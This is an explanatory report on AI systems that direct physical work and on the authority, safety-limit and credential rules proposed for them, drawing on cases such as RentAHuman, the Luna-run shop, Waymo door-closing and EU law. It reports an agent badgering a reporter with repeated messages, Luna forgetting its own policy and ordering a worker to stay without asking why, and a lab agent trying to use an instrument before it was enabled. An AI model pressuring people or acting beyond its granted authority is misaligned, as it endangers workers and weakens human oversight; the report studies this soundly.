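# Human authority, safety limits and worker credentials when AI systems direct physical work

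## What it means for an AI system to direct physical work

AI-directed work is physical work in which an AI system decides what a person should do and tells them to do it. The person may be a technician sent to a failing pump by a monitoring system, a shop assistant managed by software, or a stranger who runs an errand for a software agent (a program, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as sending messages or making payments). Warehouses and delivery firms have long used software to assign tasks, set the pace, and monitor and rate workers, a practice researchers call algorithmic management. More recently, general-purpose agents have begun to write the instructions themselves, choose someone to carry them out, and arrange the payment.

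There are four main views on what should control such instructions: limits that an organisation sets in advance, human oversight required by law, engineered controls that do not depend on anyone's judgement in the moment, or existing safety and liability law. All four need a clear idea of what an order is and where a person can stop one.

### Advice, assignment and orders

A water company might use software that reads temperature and vibration sensors on its pumps. If the software tells a technician that a bearing is running hot and suggests checking it, it gives advice, and the technician decides what to do. If it adds a routine inspection to her list for the afternoon, it assigns work. The software chooses who goes and when, but the company's maintenance plan defines the inspection. If it sends her the message "isolate pump 4 and replace the bearing by 14:00", it gives an order, meaning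 an instruction from an AI system that the employer or client expects the recipient to carry out. The person who goes is called the responder.

Whether an instruction is an order or advice depends more on what happens to a worker who ignores it than on its wording. A "suggestion" that lowers her rating when she declines it is an order in practice. An errand on an open marketplace is an offer that anyone can ignore, and it becomes an order only when someone accepts it. The distinction affects responsibility. A technician who acts on advice has made the decision and can explain it, but one who acts on an order may not know the reasons for it, so someone else must be able to give them.

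### One order from start to finish

The pump repair passes through eight stages, and a person can step in at each of them.

| Stage | What happens | Where a person can step in |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Sensors report a rising bearing temperature | An operator can check the reading against the pump |
| Decision | The software selects a repair for the same day | A supervisor can approve, change or reject the job |
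| Choice of responder | The software picks a technician who is on shift, nearby and listed as qualified | A supervisor can name somebody else |
| Order | The technician's phone shows the job, the place and the deadline | A supervisor can hold or withdraw the message |
| Acceptance | The technician takes the job | She can ask questions or refuse |
| Work on site | She isolates the pump, opens it and replaces the bearing | She, or anyone else present, can stop the work |
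| Proof of completion | She uploads a photograph and a test reading | A supervisor can inspect the repair |
| Closure | The software accepts the proof and logs or pays for the job | A supervisor can reopen it |

With a human in the loop, an order takes effect only after a person approves it. At the water company, the software would normally draft the job, and a supervisor would have to release it before it reached the technician. With a human on the loop, orders take effect at once while a person watches and can step in. The job appears on the technician's phone and the supervisor's dashboard at the same time, and the supervisor can still cancel it.

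The two arrangements differ most when the supervisor is distracted and does nothing, because the repair waits if the supervisor is in the loop but goes ahead if the supervisor is on the loop. The protection that an on-the-loop supervisor gives therefore depends on the time between the order and the first irreversible step. That may be half an hour if the technician has to drive to the site, or a few seconds if she is already standing at the valve. A company can also mix the two, requiring prior approval for work on live equipment and only monitoring routine inspections.

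Both terms usually describe a supervisor, who often has little information beyond the sensor readings the software already has. The technician is the only person at the pump and the last one who can act before the work begins. Her refusal is an override, meaning any decision by a person to refuse, stop, change or reverse an AI system's order.

### RentAHuman

RentAHuman is an online marketplace where software agents hire people for errands. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched it in early February 2026, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). People list their skills, location and price, and an agent finds them through a programming interface and assigns the task. The Decoder reported at launch that payment came in stablecoins, cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady value. People can also bid on tasks that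 agents post. According to the website gentic.news, the agent then chooses among the applicants, and the worker uploads a photograph as proof, which releases the money from escrow.

The worker accepts the order, does the work and provides proof of completion, but software can run every other stage. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) explains that a company or developer has usually connected the agent to the platform. That company or developer would be the obvious party to hold responsible for the errand, but the process doesn't require them to see it before the worker does.

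Liteplo claimed 10,000 users within 48 hours of launch, and by July 2026 the platform reported more than 776,000 sign-ups. A sign-up doesn't always mean that someone wants work, since the JURIST commentary was written by a user who joined mostly out of curiosity. Landes reported in *Rent-a-Human* that early on, when the site claimed 70,000 people, researchers could see only 83 profiles. Demand looks much smaller than supply. Semafor reported that the site carried more than 11,000 job ads by 18 February 2026 and cited examples that WIRED had found: counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour, delivering cannabidiol gummies for $75, and playing exhibition badminton for $100. None of these figures measures finished jobs, and Landes mentions a $40 parcel pickup that attracted 30 applicants but still went undone.

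The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how the WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered himself for hire at $5 an hour for two days and earned nothing. No agent approached him, so he applied for jobs himself. He got no reply about a $10 task to listen to a podcast and post about it. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to the AI company Anthropic on behalf of a start-up. When Rogers hesitated, the agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then an email. He was free to refuse and did not lose a job by it, but the agent pressured him at the stage when a person is supposed to be able to think the order over.

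An agent that was helping to run a convention provides a better example of software starting an order by itself. Semafor reported that the agent detected that beer was running low and paid a person to bring more. That order was harmless, but in the same brief item Semafor raised the worry that an agent might one day advertise for help with something like making viral DNA.

### Andon Market

At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, the person who takes orders from the AI system is an employee. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened the shop on 1 April 2026 and put Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's language model Claude, in charge. The founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar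 Store* (2026). They say they expect AI managers to come anyway and want to test, under observation, how much autonomy one can responsibly have.

Luna chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff. It works through security cameras, email, a phone line and the card. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that Luna sends staff their tasks over Slack and asks them for photographs of the shop. After the cameras showed a worker on a phone during a slow hour, Luna tightened the phone rule in the staff handbook. Petersson called the episode "dystopian" in PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

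Luna still depends on people. *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's website written in Luna's voice, states that most of Luna's daily decisions happen without human input and that it refers broken tools and strategic questions to "the Board". NBC News (2026) found that Andon Labs' staff tried not to intervene, but the shop still needed a good deal of their help. Andon Labs employs the workers, guarantees their pay and, when Luna cancels a shift, arranges what they are owed. The company wrote in its launch post that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", but added the qualification "for now" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

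The agent, Luna, had written an attendance policy under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could bring a written warning, and further lateness could bring shorter hours or dismissal. It failed to apply the policy to one employee, who came late to 17 of 23 shifts and once, working alone on a Sunday, opened the shop 68 minutes late. The Indian newspaper Mint quotes logs in which Luna excused the delays. When the employee promised to arrive at 10:45, Luna replied that this was "no problem at all"; the employee clocked in at 11:08. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) relays Andon Labs' explanation that the handbook had "disappeared from Luna's memory".

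People at Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its stored files for the handbook. Once it had the policy, the agent proposed a documented verbal warning because its files contained no record of an earlier formal step. Andon Labs replied that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place, and Luna then recommended dismissal. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) reports that staff at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had proposed that a person handle the dismissal in a conversation.

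On 14 August 2026 Andon Labs announced that, for the first time to its knowledge, "an AI boss has fired a human employee". In its longer account, the company conceded that the agent, Luna, "needed a nudge from us" (quoted in Pirate Wires, 2026). Judging by the logs, Luna made a recommendation after two human prompts, and people made the decision. It may not have been the first such case either. Futurism describes an earlier Amazon system that, according to a letter The Verge obtained, generated warnings and terminations over productivity without input from supervisors. Amazon disputed the report.

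The accounts conflict about earlier warnings, which matters to anyone trying to trace such a decision. Stan writes that Luna had spent months issuing progressive warnings and arranging extra training. In Mint's extracts, Luna excused the lateness and had no formal step on file. Perhaps people gave the warnings and nobody recorded them where Luna could find them, but neither account includes this explanation. Either way, the recommendation changed because of a statement that Luna's files did not support.

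The clearest order in the case came when the same employee, alone in the shop, sent a message about going out. Luna replied, "STOP, please do not leave." It wrote that customers were inside and nobody else was working, and told the employee to turn back at once if already outside. In Mint's account, no person approved the message before it was sent, so any supervisor was at most on the loop. The order failed, and at 16:10 the door camera showed the shop empty, with the door open and the sign lit. The agent could only log the incident for the Board. It wrote in that entry that the dismissal had already been approved, so the walk-out did not cause it.

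Most managers would have wanted the employee to stay, but Luna dismissed the reason for leaving without knowing what it was. "Whatever it is, it is not worth leaving the store open," Luna wrote, and it asked for an explanation only after the employee had come back. The employee had apparently gone shopping, but someone who smelled gas and sent an equally vague first message would have received the same instruction.

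This evidence comes from one small shop, and from logs that the company running the experiment selected and published. Barmann regards the shop chiefly as a marketing tool. Staff opinions conflict too much to be a guide. One worker told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had, under "a damn near non-entity", while others quoted in Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* found the experience "nauseating and disgusting". Luna's memory lapse is more informative because it fits an older pattern. In *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), Andon Labs judged its vending-machine agents "clearly not ready" to manage businesses by themselves and found them weak at long-term planning. A year later, on a newer model, Luna could write a sensible rule and apply it when reminded, but did not reliably remember it otherwise. It could forget a safety rule in the same way. Its hiring judgment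 was also questionable, since it quickly recommended a candidate for the vacancy who was possibly under-qualified and had missed the first interview.

### Closing robotaxi doors

Commercial AI-directed work can be very dull. Waymo's driverless taxis cannot drive on while a door is open, and passengers sometimes leave one ajar. Euronews (2026) reported that in February 2026 Waymo and the delivery platform DoorDash confirmed a pilot programme in which a system alerts nearby gig workers, who come and shut the door. The pilot runs in Atlanta, where one courier was offered around $10, according to 404 Media's *Waymo Is Getting DoorDashers to Close Doors on Self Driving Cars*. In Los Angeles the same job has paid $20 to $24.

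The companies say in their joint statement that "nearby Dashers are notified", but not who or what decides to send for one. This hardly matters when the car is at the kerb. But InsideEVs describes a power cut in San Francisco that knocked out traffic lights and left robotaxis waiting in the middle of intersections, where some riders gave up and walked off without closing the door properly. Shutting one of those doors means walking into a junction with no working signals. The job has the same name and perhaps the same price, but only the person at the roadside can see how much the risk has changed.

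### Why physical orders need rules of their own

Many digital mistakes can be reversed. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, refund a wrong charge or correct a price. Some can't be reversed, such as a data leak, and some physical errors are easy to fix. But if a worker opens the wrong valve, touches a live conductor or falls from a roof, correcting the software won't undo the harm, so the check has to come before the work.

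The other difference is what the responder can see. Andon Labs runs a café in Stockholm under an agent called Mona, which ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff said they could not cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and dropped the idea only after they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026) tells this as a funny story in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, and it is funny because the baristas knew the oven and felt free to object. The person on site does not always have the better view. A monitoring system may hold readings from upstream of the pump that the technician cannot observe, so her refusal is a good reason to pause the job and check, but it does not prove that the order was wrong.

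Orders for physical work therefore have to meet four requirements:

- Each order needs traceable authority, a record that links it to the person or organisation that allowed the system to give it and that answers for it.
- It has to stay within safety limits, which are stated conditions or quantities that no order may breach, such as an approach distance, a weather threshold or a maximum shift length.
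- The responder must be qualified for the work, and a credential (a licence, a certificate or an employer's authorisation) is the usual evidence of that.
- The responder must have both the right and the duty to refuse or stop work that looks dangerous.

The requirements depend on one another. A right to refuse does little to protect workers who do not know the work well enough to recognise the danger. Even a perfect record of who authorised an order helps only after an accident, unless the prospect of being held responsible makes that person more careful beforehand.

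## The case for letting AI give orders within set limits

An organisation can decide in advance which orders an AI system may give, and let the qualified technician who receives each order make the final decision on it. Nobody then has to approve jobs one by one. One reason to do this is that approval from a dashboard delays the job and adds little, because the technician will see things at the site that a remote approver can't. If only one person can check an order, it makes sense for the technician to do it.

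Human approval also becomes a less effective check as the number of orders grows. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), produced with the consultancy Capgemini, warns that frequent checkpoints can turn into routine approvals when there are more actions than anyone can review carefully. Tired reviewers also tend to defer to the system. A written limit applies to every order in the same way, however many the system gives.

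### The transformer example

Jeff Whatcott (2026) made a detailed version of this case in *Rentahuman.ai is a stunt, but the architecture is real* on 12 February, ten days after RentAHuman's launch. He called the marketplace a "governance catastrophe" because it had no robust identity checks on the agents posting tasks, no safety assessment of the tasks and no check of workers' credentials. But he thought the mechanism was useful. An agent can request a person's work through the same kind of interface it uses to query a database, and a company could use such an interface to connect its monitoring systems to its own trained staff.

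He wants to reduce delays in responding to faults. Software may detect a fault in milliseconds, but the alert can take hours or days to reach a technician because it first passes through a dashboard, an operator, a ticket system and a dispatcher. In his example of a restaurant chain, a warning that three walk-in coolers are warming up arrives in a manager's inbox with fifty other notifications.

His main example is a remote electrical transformer. An agent monitoring its vibration sensors forecasts a 94% chance of failure within four hours. It searches the workforce system for a technician who is available, within range and certified for high-voltage work, and finds one 53 minutes' drive away. She receives the task, a risk assessment and the location, and accepts. At the site she finds a construction crew jackhammering bedrock ten feet from the transformer. The jackhammering caused the vibration,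 so she rejects the diagnosis, photographs the crew and sends the correction back to the system.

Whatcott, a consultant who sells such services, invented this example. *From Diagnosis to Deployment*, the services page of his firm Seampoint, offers to sort a client's tasks "by delegation category" and to write the specifications for AI systems and the staff around them. The firm says it takes no referral fees from software vendors, which removes one conflict of interest, but it still earns money when companies decide they need this kind of design work.

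Even as an illustration, the story supports less than Whatcott concludes from it. The technician had two chances to object, first on the phone and then at the site. When she accepted the job, she knew only what the software had sent her, so she was in no better position to judge it than a supervisor. She learned about the jackhammer only after driving for 53 minutes, when she was already standing next to equipment that the system had predicted would fail. She caught the error because its cause was loud and visible, and a hidden sensor fault would have been much harder to spot.

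The worker's diagnosis could also be wrong. Outside vibration can mask an internal fault, and a mistaken correction would teach the system to ignore the next real fault. Giving a qualified person the final say is a good check on an order, but someone still has to test the equipment before the company treats her answer as correct. The arrangement also assumes that she feels free to refuse, which is a separate question about how workers behave.

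### Three classes of order

A delegation boundary sets out in writing which orders the system may give alone, which need a person's approval, and which it may never give. Whatcott wants every company that connects software to its workforce to write one. A water company might let its system order a routine inspection of an accessible pump during working hours. It might require approval before anyone isolates a pump that supplies a hospital, and forbid the system from ever sending a technician alone into a confined space.

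Most organisations already have such boundaries, but Whatcott observes that they are implicit in workflows and managers' habits. Everyone may know, for example, to ring the duty engineer before shutting down a certain line. Software can't follow a habit that nobody has written down, so a company has to settle questions it could previously leave vague.

Orders in the forbidden class stay off limits "regardless of confidence level", in Whatcott's words, even if the system is 99% confident in its forecast. Confidence only determines whether the remaining orders can go out automatically or must wait for a person.

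A job can also change class after the system orders it. An inspection becomes a repair when the technician opens the casing, and closing a robotaxi's door is a different job in a junction where the traffic lights are out. The boundary therefore has to apply to each new step. Permission to order an inspection does not include permission to order the work that the inspection shows is needed.

### What a visit is worth

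Whatcott compares the power to dispatch workers to a corporate credit card. He puts the cost of sending a technician to a remote site at $500 to $2,000, so a system that reacts to every small fluctuation could soon exhaust a maintenance budget. He proposes multiplying the probability of a failure by its cost and comparing the result with the price of the visit.

Suppose a visit costs $1,500 and a transformer failure costs $50,000. The visit breaks even when the probability of failure is $1,500 ÷ $50,000, or 3%. At 94%, the visit is worth 0.94 × $50,000 = $47,000, or $45,500 after its cost, and the system can approve it automatically. At 4%, it is worth $2,000, or $500 after its cost. Because that margin is thin, Whatcott would send the request to a person he calls an "AI Action Underwriter", who manages the system's budget the way an insurance underwriter weighs risks.

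Waiting for approval also costs the company much more on urgent requests than on doubtful ones, which is probably the best economic argument for letting some orders go out without approval. Suppose a failing transformer is equally likely to fail at any moment in the four hours. If the technician waits ten minutes for approval of the 94% request, the chance that the transformer fails in that time is 0.94 × 10/240, or about 3.9%, which costs the company nearly $2,000 on average. The same wait costs about $83 for the 4% request, so the company can afford to have somebody think about the doubtful cases.

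The calculation depends on a calibrated forecast, which means that about 94 of every 100 alerts marked 94% would end in failure if nobody came. In the strong case, the visit would still be worth $20,000 if the true probability were 40%, but in the weak case, a true probability of 2% would turn the $500 profit into a $500 loss. Calibration is hard to check because a successful repair prevents the failure that would have confirmed the forecast, so the company has to rely on what technicians find when they open the equipment.

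Whatcott also assumes that a visit always prevents the failure, but his technician needs 53 minutes to arrive. If the failures are spread evenly over time, about 22% of them would happen while she was still driving. That lowers the value of the 94% visit from $47,000 to about $36,600, and the value of the 4% visit to about $1,560, which barely covers its cost. Both figures hold only if she fixes the transformer as soon as she arrives.

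The most serious omission is the risk to the technician. Suppose each visit carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harm valued at $10 million. That adds an expected cost of $1,000 per visit. The table excludes driving time and changes only the expected cost of harm.

| | 94% chance of failure | 4% chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss avoided | $47,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost of the visit | −$1,500 | −$1,500 |
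| Result under Whatcott's rule | $45,500 | $500 |
| Expected harm to the technician | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Corrected result | $44,500 | −$500 |

The break-even probability rises from 3% to 5%, so a visit with a 4% chance of preventing a failure is no longer worth making. Over 10,000 such visits, the company would spend $15 million, prevent 400 failures that would have cost $20 million in total, and expect one harm costing $10 million. If it left the harm out of its accounts, it would record a profit of $5 million.

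Adding the missing term does not fully repair the rule, because the risk to the technician varies with the state of the transformer. One that is likely to fail within hours is more dangerous to stand beside than a healthy one, so a higher forecast makes the visit both more valuable and more dangerous. With the same figures, the corrected rule would also still approve the 94% visit until the chance of the $10 million harm reached about 1 in 220, and few people would accept those odds for a routine callout. The safety limit therefore has to be a separate condition that no expected saving can outweigh. Whatcott's spending rule has no such condition, although he lists "safety parameters" among the things a governed system needs.

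### The World Economic Forum's authorization profile

Whatcott describes the boundary but doesn't specify a format for the document. The World Economic Forum's guide provides one, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP). An organisation completes a profile for each use of an agent, so the same software needs two profiles if it works in two workflows.

| Section | What the organisation records |
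|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | The agent's purpose, the tasks outside its scope and a named owner |
| B. Operating context | The workflow, users, systems, types of data and jurisdictions |
| C. Authority and consequential events | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions, with a checkpoint and an approver for each event with serious effects |
| D. Controls and enforcement | The technical means that hold the agent to its limits, including logs and safe shutdown |
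| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | The tests that the agent must pass before release and before it gets more authority |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Performance in use, failures and every material change |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorization | The approvals, the frequency of review and the events that require a new approval |

Section C has almost the same three classes as Whatcott's boundary. The World Economic Forum also suggests spending caps and limits on the rate of actions, which would help with a weakness in his rule. If a construction project shakes twenty transformers, it could produce twenty alerts that each justify a visit under that rule. A cap would stop the system after the first few and make somebody look for a common cause.

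Two people have to approve the design. The deployment owner answers for the agent's results in the workflow, and the accountable risk owner accepts the risk on the organisation's behalf. Both sign again before the agent goes live, along with security or compliance staff if the level of risk requires it. The approval has no fixed expiry date, and each organisation sets its own review schedule. It must also renew the approval after an incident, or when the agent's behaviour drifts or its scope, tools, authority or surroundings change. Any increase in authority needs new test evidence and new signatures. This process can be stricter or looser than an annual review, depending on whether the organisation notices the changes.

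The form has large gaps when applied to physical work. It has no field for the responder's credentials, the hazards of the site, or how a worker can refuse an order. It lists safety as just one kind of consequence, alongside legal, financial and reputational effects. Its emergency measures are pausing the agent, revoking its access and reversing the workflow, which are measures for office software. None of them reaches a technician who already has the transformer open. A utility could add the missing fields, for example by listing the required credential beside each permitted order and logging every refusal as a possible incident.

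The guide recommends starting with work where errors are reversible and have small consequences. By that standard, the restaurant cooler would be a sensible first trial and the high-voltage transformer would be a poor one.

### Where software already directs the work

Software has assigned field work for decades. *AIQ* (2018), a paper by a scheduling vendor, claims that the vendor's product was scheduling large field-service operations by the 1990s, at a quality "far above that of any human being". More recently, Contractor's *The Rise of Agentic AI is Transforming the Skilled Trades* promised plumbing and electrical firms an agent that dispatches technicians "without constant supervision". Both are sales arguments, and neither includes an independent measurement.

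Google's data centres provide much better evidence. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that prescribes repairs for technicians to carry out. Monitoring software takes a failing machine out of service and tests it. The model then estimates which of more than 100 replaceable parts is faulty, and the system selects the next step in a fixed plan for that part. For a processor, the plan is to remove and reconnect it, then replace it, then replace the motherboard. The machine is tested again after each repair. If it keeps failing beyond a set number of rounds, expert technicians take over the diagnosis.

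The team tested HardwareDx in live operation by randomly assigning machines to it or to the older software. Average repair time fell by 18.3% on machines with Nvidia's H100 chips and by 16.1% on machines with one of Google's own chips. The H100 result comes from only 225 repair periods and has a standard error of 7.6 percentage points, so the true reduction could plausibly be between 3% and 33%. The result for Google's chip comes from 2,567 periods and is more precise, with a likely range of 11% to 21%. Google's employees were testing their own system, but random assignment makes the test far more convincing than a vendor's survey.

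It does not show what a company gains by removing human approval, though, because it compared better software orders with worse ones. The older system, which consisted of many hundreds of hand-maintained rules, also prescribed repairs. The conditions were also unusually forgiving, because the machine was already out of service, a wrong repair mostly wasted time, and a test checked every result. Wen and colleagues still mention the danger of swapping high-voltage components that nobody has powered down. This is one reason they give why a second version of the model, which learns from past repairs, should avoid actions that technicians have rarely taken in similar cases.

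The delay that worries Whatcott occurs in this industry. *SIGMA* (2025) describes an AI training platform whose operators used to report broken machines by hand. A team at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, then verified each fault and took the machine away for repair. The process took days. The platform now opens the repair ticket itself, and Azure's automation immediately withdraws the machine and starts either the repair or a manual diagnosis. This change removed a human check between detection and repair, as Whatcott proposes, but the paper is an engineering account, not a controlled comparison.

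People may also end up with the harder jobs under such arrangements. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) reports that in April 2018, software at Facebook repaired 99.7% of failures in one common type of network switch by itself and alerted a technician to the rest. A company that judges the danger of its orders by the average fault could therefore underestimate the danger its technicians face.

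A chemistry laboratory in Toronto has tried the other half of the proposal, in which a person approves the limits once and the system then works alone. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues let an agent run a measuring instrument within an approved method, set of samples and number of injections. The agent directed a machine rather than staff, but the arrangement otherwise resembles Whatcott's. It submitted 13 samples during the longest stretch without a message from the researcher, which lasted almost eight and a half hours. Software checks refused or deferred 12 of its 465 tool calls. One was an attempt to use the instrument before the researcher had enabled the agent, and most of the others were duplicates or queue conflicts.

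The weak point was the limit on injections. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30 in order to measure every sample. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the record, skipping the approval step. Nothing went wrong, and the campaign used only 20 injections. But people will want to change limits in the middle of a job, and if the proper procedure is slow or missing, they will work around it. Liu and colleagues add that their checks cannot tell whether an experiment is chemically hazardous, and that nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, treats laboratories of this kind as evidence about bounded tasks, which seems right.

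Evidence from child protection suggests that people who allocate work from a desk can make a useful contribution. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in which an algorithm advised staff deciding which cases to investigate. Hospital admissions of children for injuries fell by 21%. The staff moved investigations towards children at greater risk without simply following the algorithm's predictions, and Grimon and Mills estimate that staff and the algorithm together would do better than full automation. The trial did not test full automation, and these decisions do not have to be made within minutes. Still, the findings suggest that a company should find out what its dispatchers know before it removes them.

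The technician's last word also applies only to orders that somebody receives. In Craighead County, Arkansas, an AI system answers non-emergency calls, as Taylor reports in *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%*. Early on, it told some people who had been in car crashes to file a report online, although the county always sends an officer to a crash. No officer could object, because none had received an order. A company that relies on its responders to catch mistakes also needs someone to review the alerts to which the system sent nobody.

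## The case for human oversight required by law

A company that writes its own delegation boundary can also redraw it, for instance when approvals cost too much. Unions, many labour lawyers and several legislatures therefore want the law to set part of the boundary. They argue that people subject to a machine's decisions need a responsible human who can change those decisions, and that employers will not reliably provide one unless the law requires it.

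The second claim rests on the fact that the company pays the supervisor who checks orders, while much of the benefit goes to the worker who avoids an injury. In the transformer example, a company recorded a profit on visits that were not worth the risk to the technician, because it left that risk out of its accounts. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), a statement calling for new laws on gig work, reports that some workers accepted unsafe jobs because of bonuses, ratings and other pressure from the software. Human Rights Watch campaigns for these laws and does not give the share of workers who described this, but the account is plausible, since workers whose ratings fall when they refuse a job have a reason to accept unsafe ones.

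The same statement cites a study by the Technical University of Dresden, which found that German delivery riders had nearly one traffic accident a year on average, and about five in their first year. Inexperience and traffic could explain much of that gap under a human dispatcher too. Still, new riders seem to have the greatest need for somebody to question an order, since they have had the least time to learn which ones are questionable.

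Some companies keep people involved voluntarily, as Andon Labs did when its agent Luna recommended a dismissal. But Andon Labs was running a public experiment with its reputation at stake, and workers can't enforce a safeguard that their employer is free to withdraw.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its strictest duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. It divides them between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

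- understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

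Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers must suspend a system's use if they have reason to think it endangers health or safety.

At the water company, "authority" would mean that the supervisor can cancel the pump repair herself. If she has to ring a manager who may not answer until the technician has opened the casing, she can only recommend cancelling it. "Competence" would include knowing that a nearby building site can cause the same vibration as a worn bearing.

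Neither article requires a person to approve each order, so an order need not wait for a distracted supervisor. Having a human on the loop can satisfy Article 14 if the supervisor has the means and the time to step in.

The requirement of a safe state also needs care when applied to physical work. Stopping a program that sorts job applications leaves the applications where they are. But if the water company stops its dispatch software while a technician has a pump in pieces, the technician may be unsafe even if the software is in a safe state. A stop procedure for AI-directed work has to include telling the people on site, and somebody must then decide whether they should finish the repair, make the equipment safe or leave.

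These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, deferred them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

### Whether dispatching a technician is high-risk

Even in December 2027, Articles 14 and 26 may not cover the pump order. The employment entry in Annex III lists systems that recruit people, make decisions affecting the terms, promotion or termination of a working relationship, or monitor and evaluate performance and behaviour. It also lists systems that allocate tasks, but only if they do so "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics".

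Suppose the water company's software picks the nearest technician on shift with the right certificate. The more natural reading of "traits or characteristics" is that it refers to what a person is like. On that reading, dispatch by location and certificate falls outside the entry, because these show only whether a technician may do the job and how soon she can arrive. But the Act does not define the phrase, and one could argue that a certificate is a personal characteristic because it belongs to an individual and records something about her. A company that relies on the narrower reading therefore takes some legal risk.

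Small changes to the software would bring it inside.

| What the software does | Likely position under Annex III |
|---|---|
| Sends the nearest technician with the right certificate | Probably outside the employment entry |
| Prefers technicians who accept jobs quickly or finish them fast | Inside, because it allocates tasks by individual behaviour |
| Sends the nearest technician, then scores her work | Inside, because it evaluates performance |
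| Acts as a safety component in running the water supply | Inside a separate entry on critical infrastructure |

The last row could matter to the water company. The Act's introductory recitals list water-pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component, so software that guards against a dangerous loss of pressure may be high-risk whether or not it holds data about staff. A program that only predicts when an ordinary bearing will wear out has a weaker connection to safety.

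Listed systems are also exempt if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. A company could try to describe dispatching as such a task, but it couldn't use the exemption if the software profiles people, which includes analysing their performance at work.

The wording favours cruder software. A system that sends a different technician because the first has twice struggled with this type of pump is allocating work by individual behaviour, so the full set of duties applies. A system that ignores her record and sends her because she is closest probably avoids those duties, though the first system may well be safer for her. Lawmakers worried about discrimination and surveillance had good reason to draw the line at personal data, but physical danger depends at least as much on the task, and the employment entry leaves out how dangerous the task is.

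An agent like Luna would be easier to classify if it managed a shop in the EU. Luna watched a worker through cameras, tracked lateness and recommended a dismissal, all of which fall within the employment entry. Because the classification depends on the system's intended use, the overseer would also need the power to reverse Luna's order not to leave the shop. A company that turns a general-purpose model into a high-risk system for managing staff can take on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's.

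### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually known as the Platform Work Directive, covers software that takes or supports decisions significantly affecting people who work through digital labour platforms. This expressly includes decisions affecting the organisation of work assignments, safety and health. Coverage does not depend on whether the software considers workers' traits, so software that assigns couriers by location alone can be covered.

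The requirement applies only to digital labour platforms. Such a platform provides a service at a customer's request, at least partly at a distance by electronic means, organises paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service, and uses automated monitoring or decision-making. A delivery app meets this definition, but a water company that dispatches its own technicians almost certainly does not, even if it uses the same software.

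Article 10 requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee automated decisions and evaluate their effects. Those people must have the competence, training and authority to do this, including the authority to override a decision. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing their job, a protection that Article 26 of the AI Act does not give. The platform must carry out a full evaluation at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. Only a human may restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or make any other decision that harms the worker as much.

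Article 11 gives workers the right to an explanation of any decision made or supported by an automated system, and to a contact person to discuss it with. They can then ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing without undue delay and within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if it cannot, pay compensation. The article does not cover self-employed traders who already count as business users of online marketplaces under a separate EU regulation.

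A two-week limit suits a dispute over a suspended account but is much too slow for a courier who has been ordered to cross a flooded street. Article 10 lets an overseer cancel that order but doesn't require an overseer to review it first, and no provision entitles the courier to a response within minutes.

Article 12 deals more directly with what workers are ordered to do. Platforms must assess the risks their automated systems create, including accidents, and introduce preventive measures. They may not use those systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on workers or otherwise endangers them. In the case of the robotaxi doors, a platform would have to consider in advance what happens when the car has stopped in a junction with no working signals. It might exclude such cars from the scheme, which would protect couriers better than a review after one had been hit.

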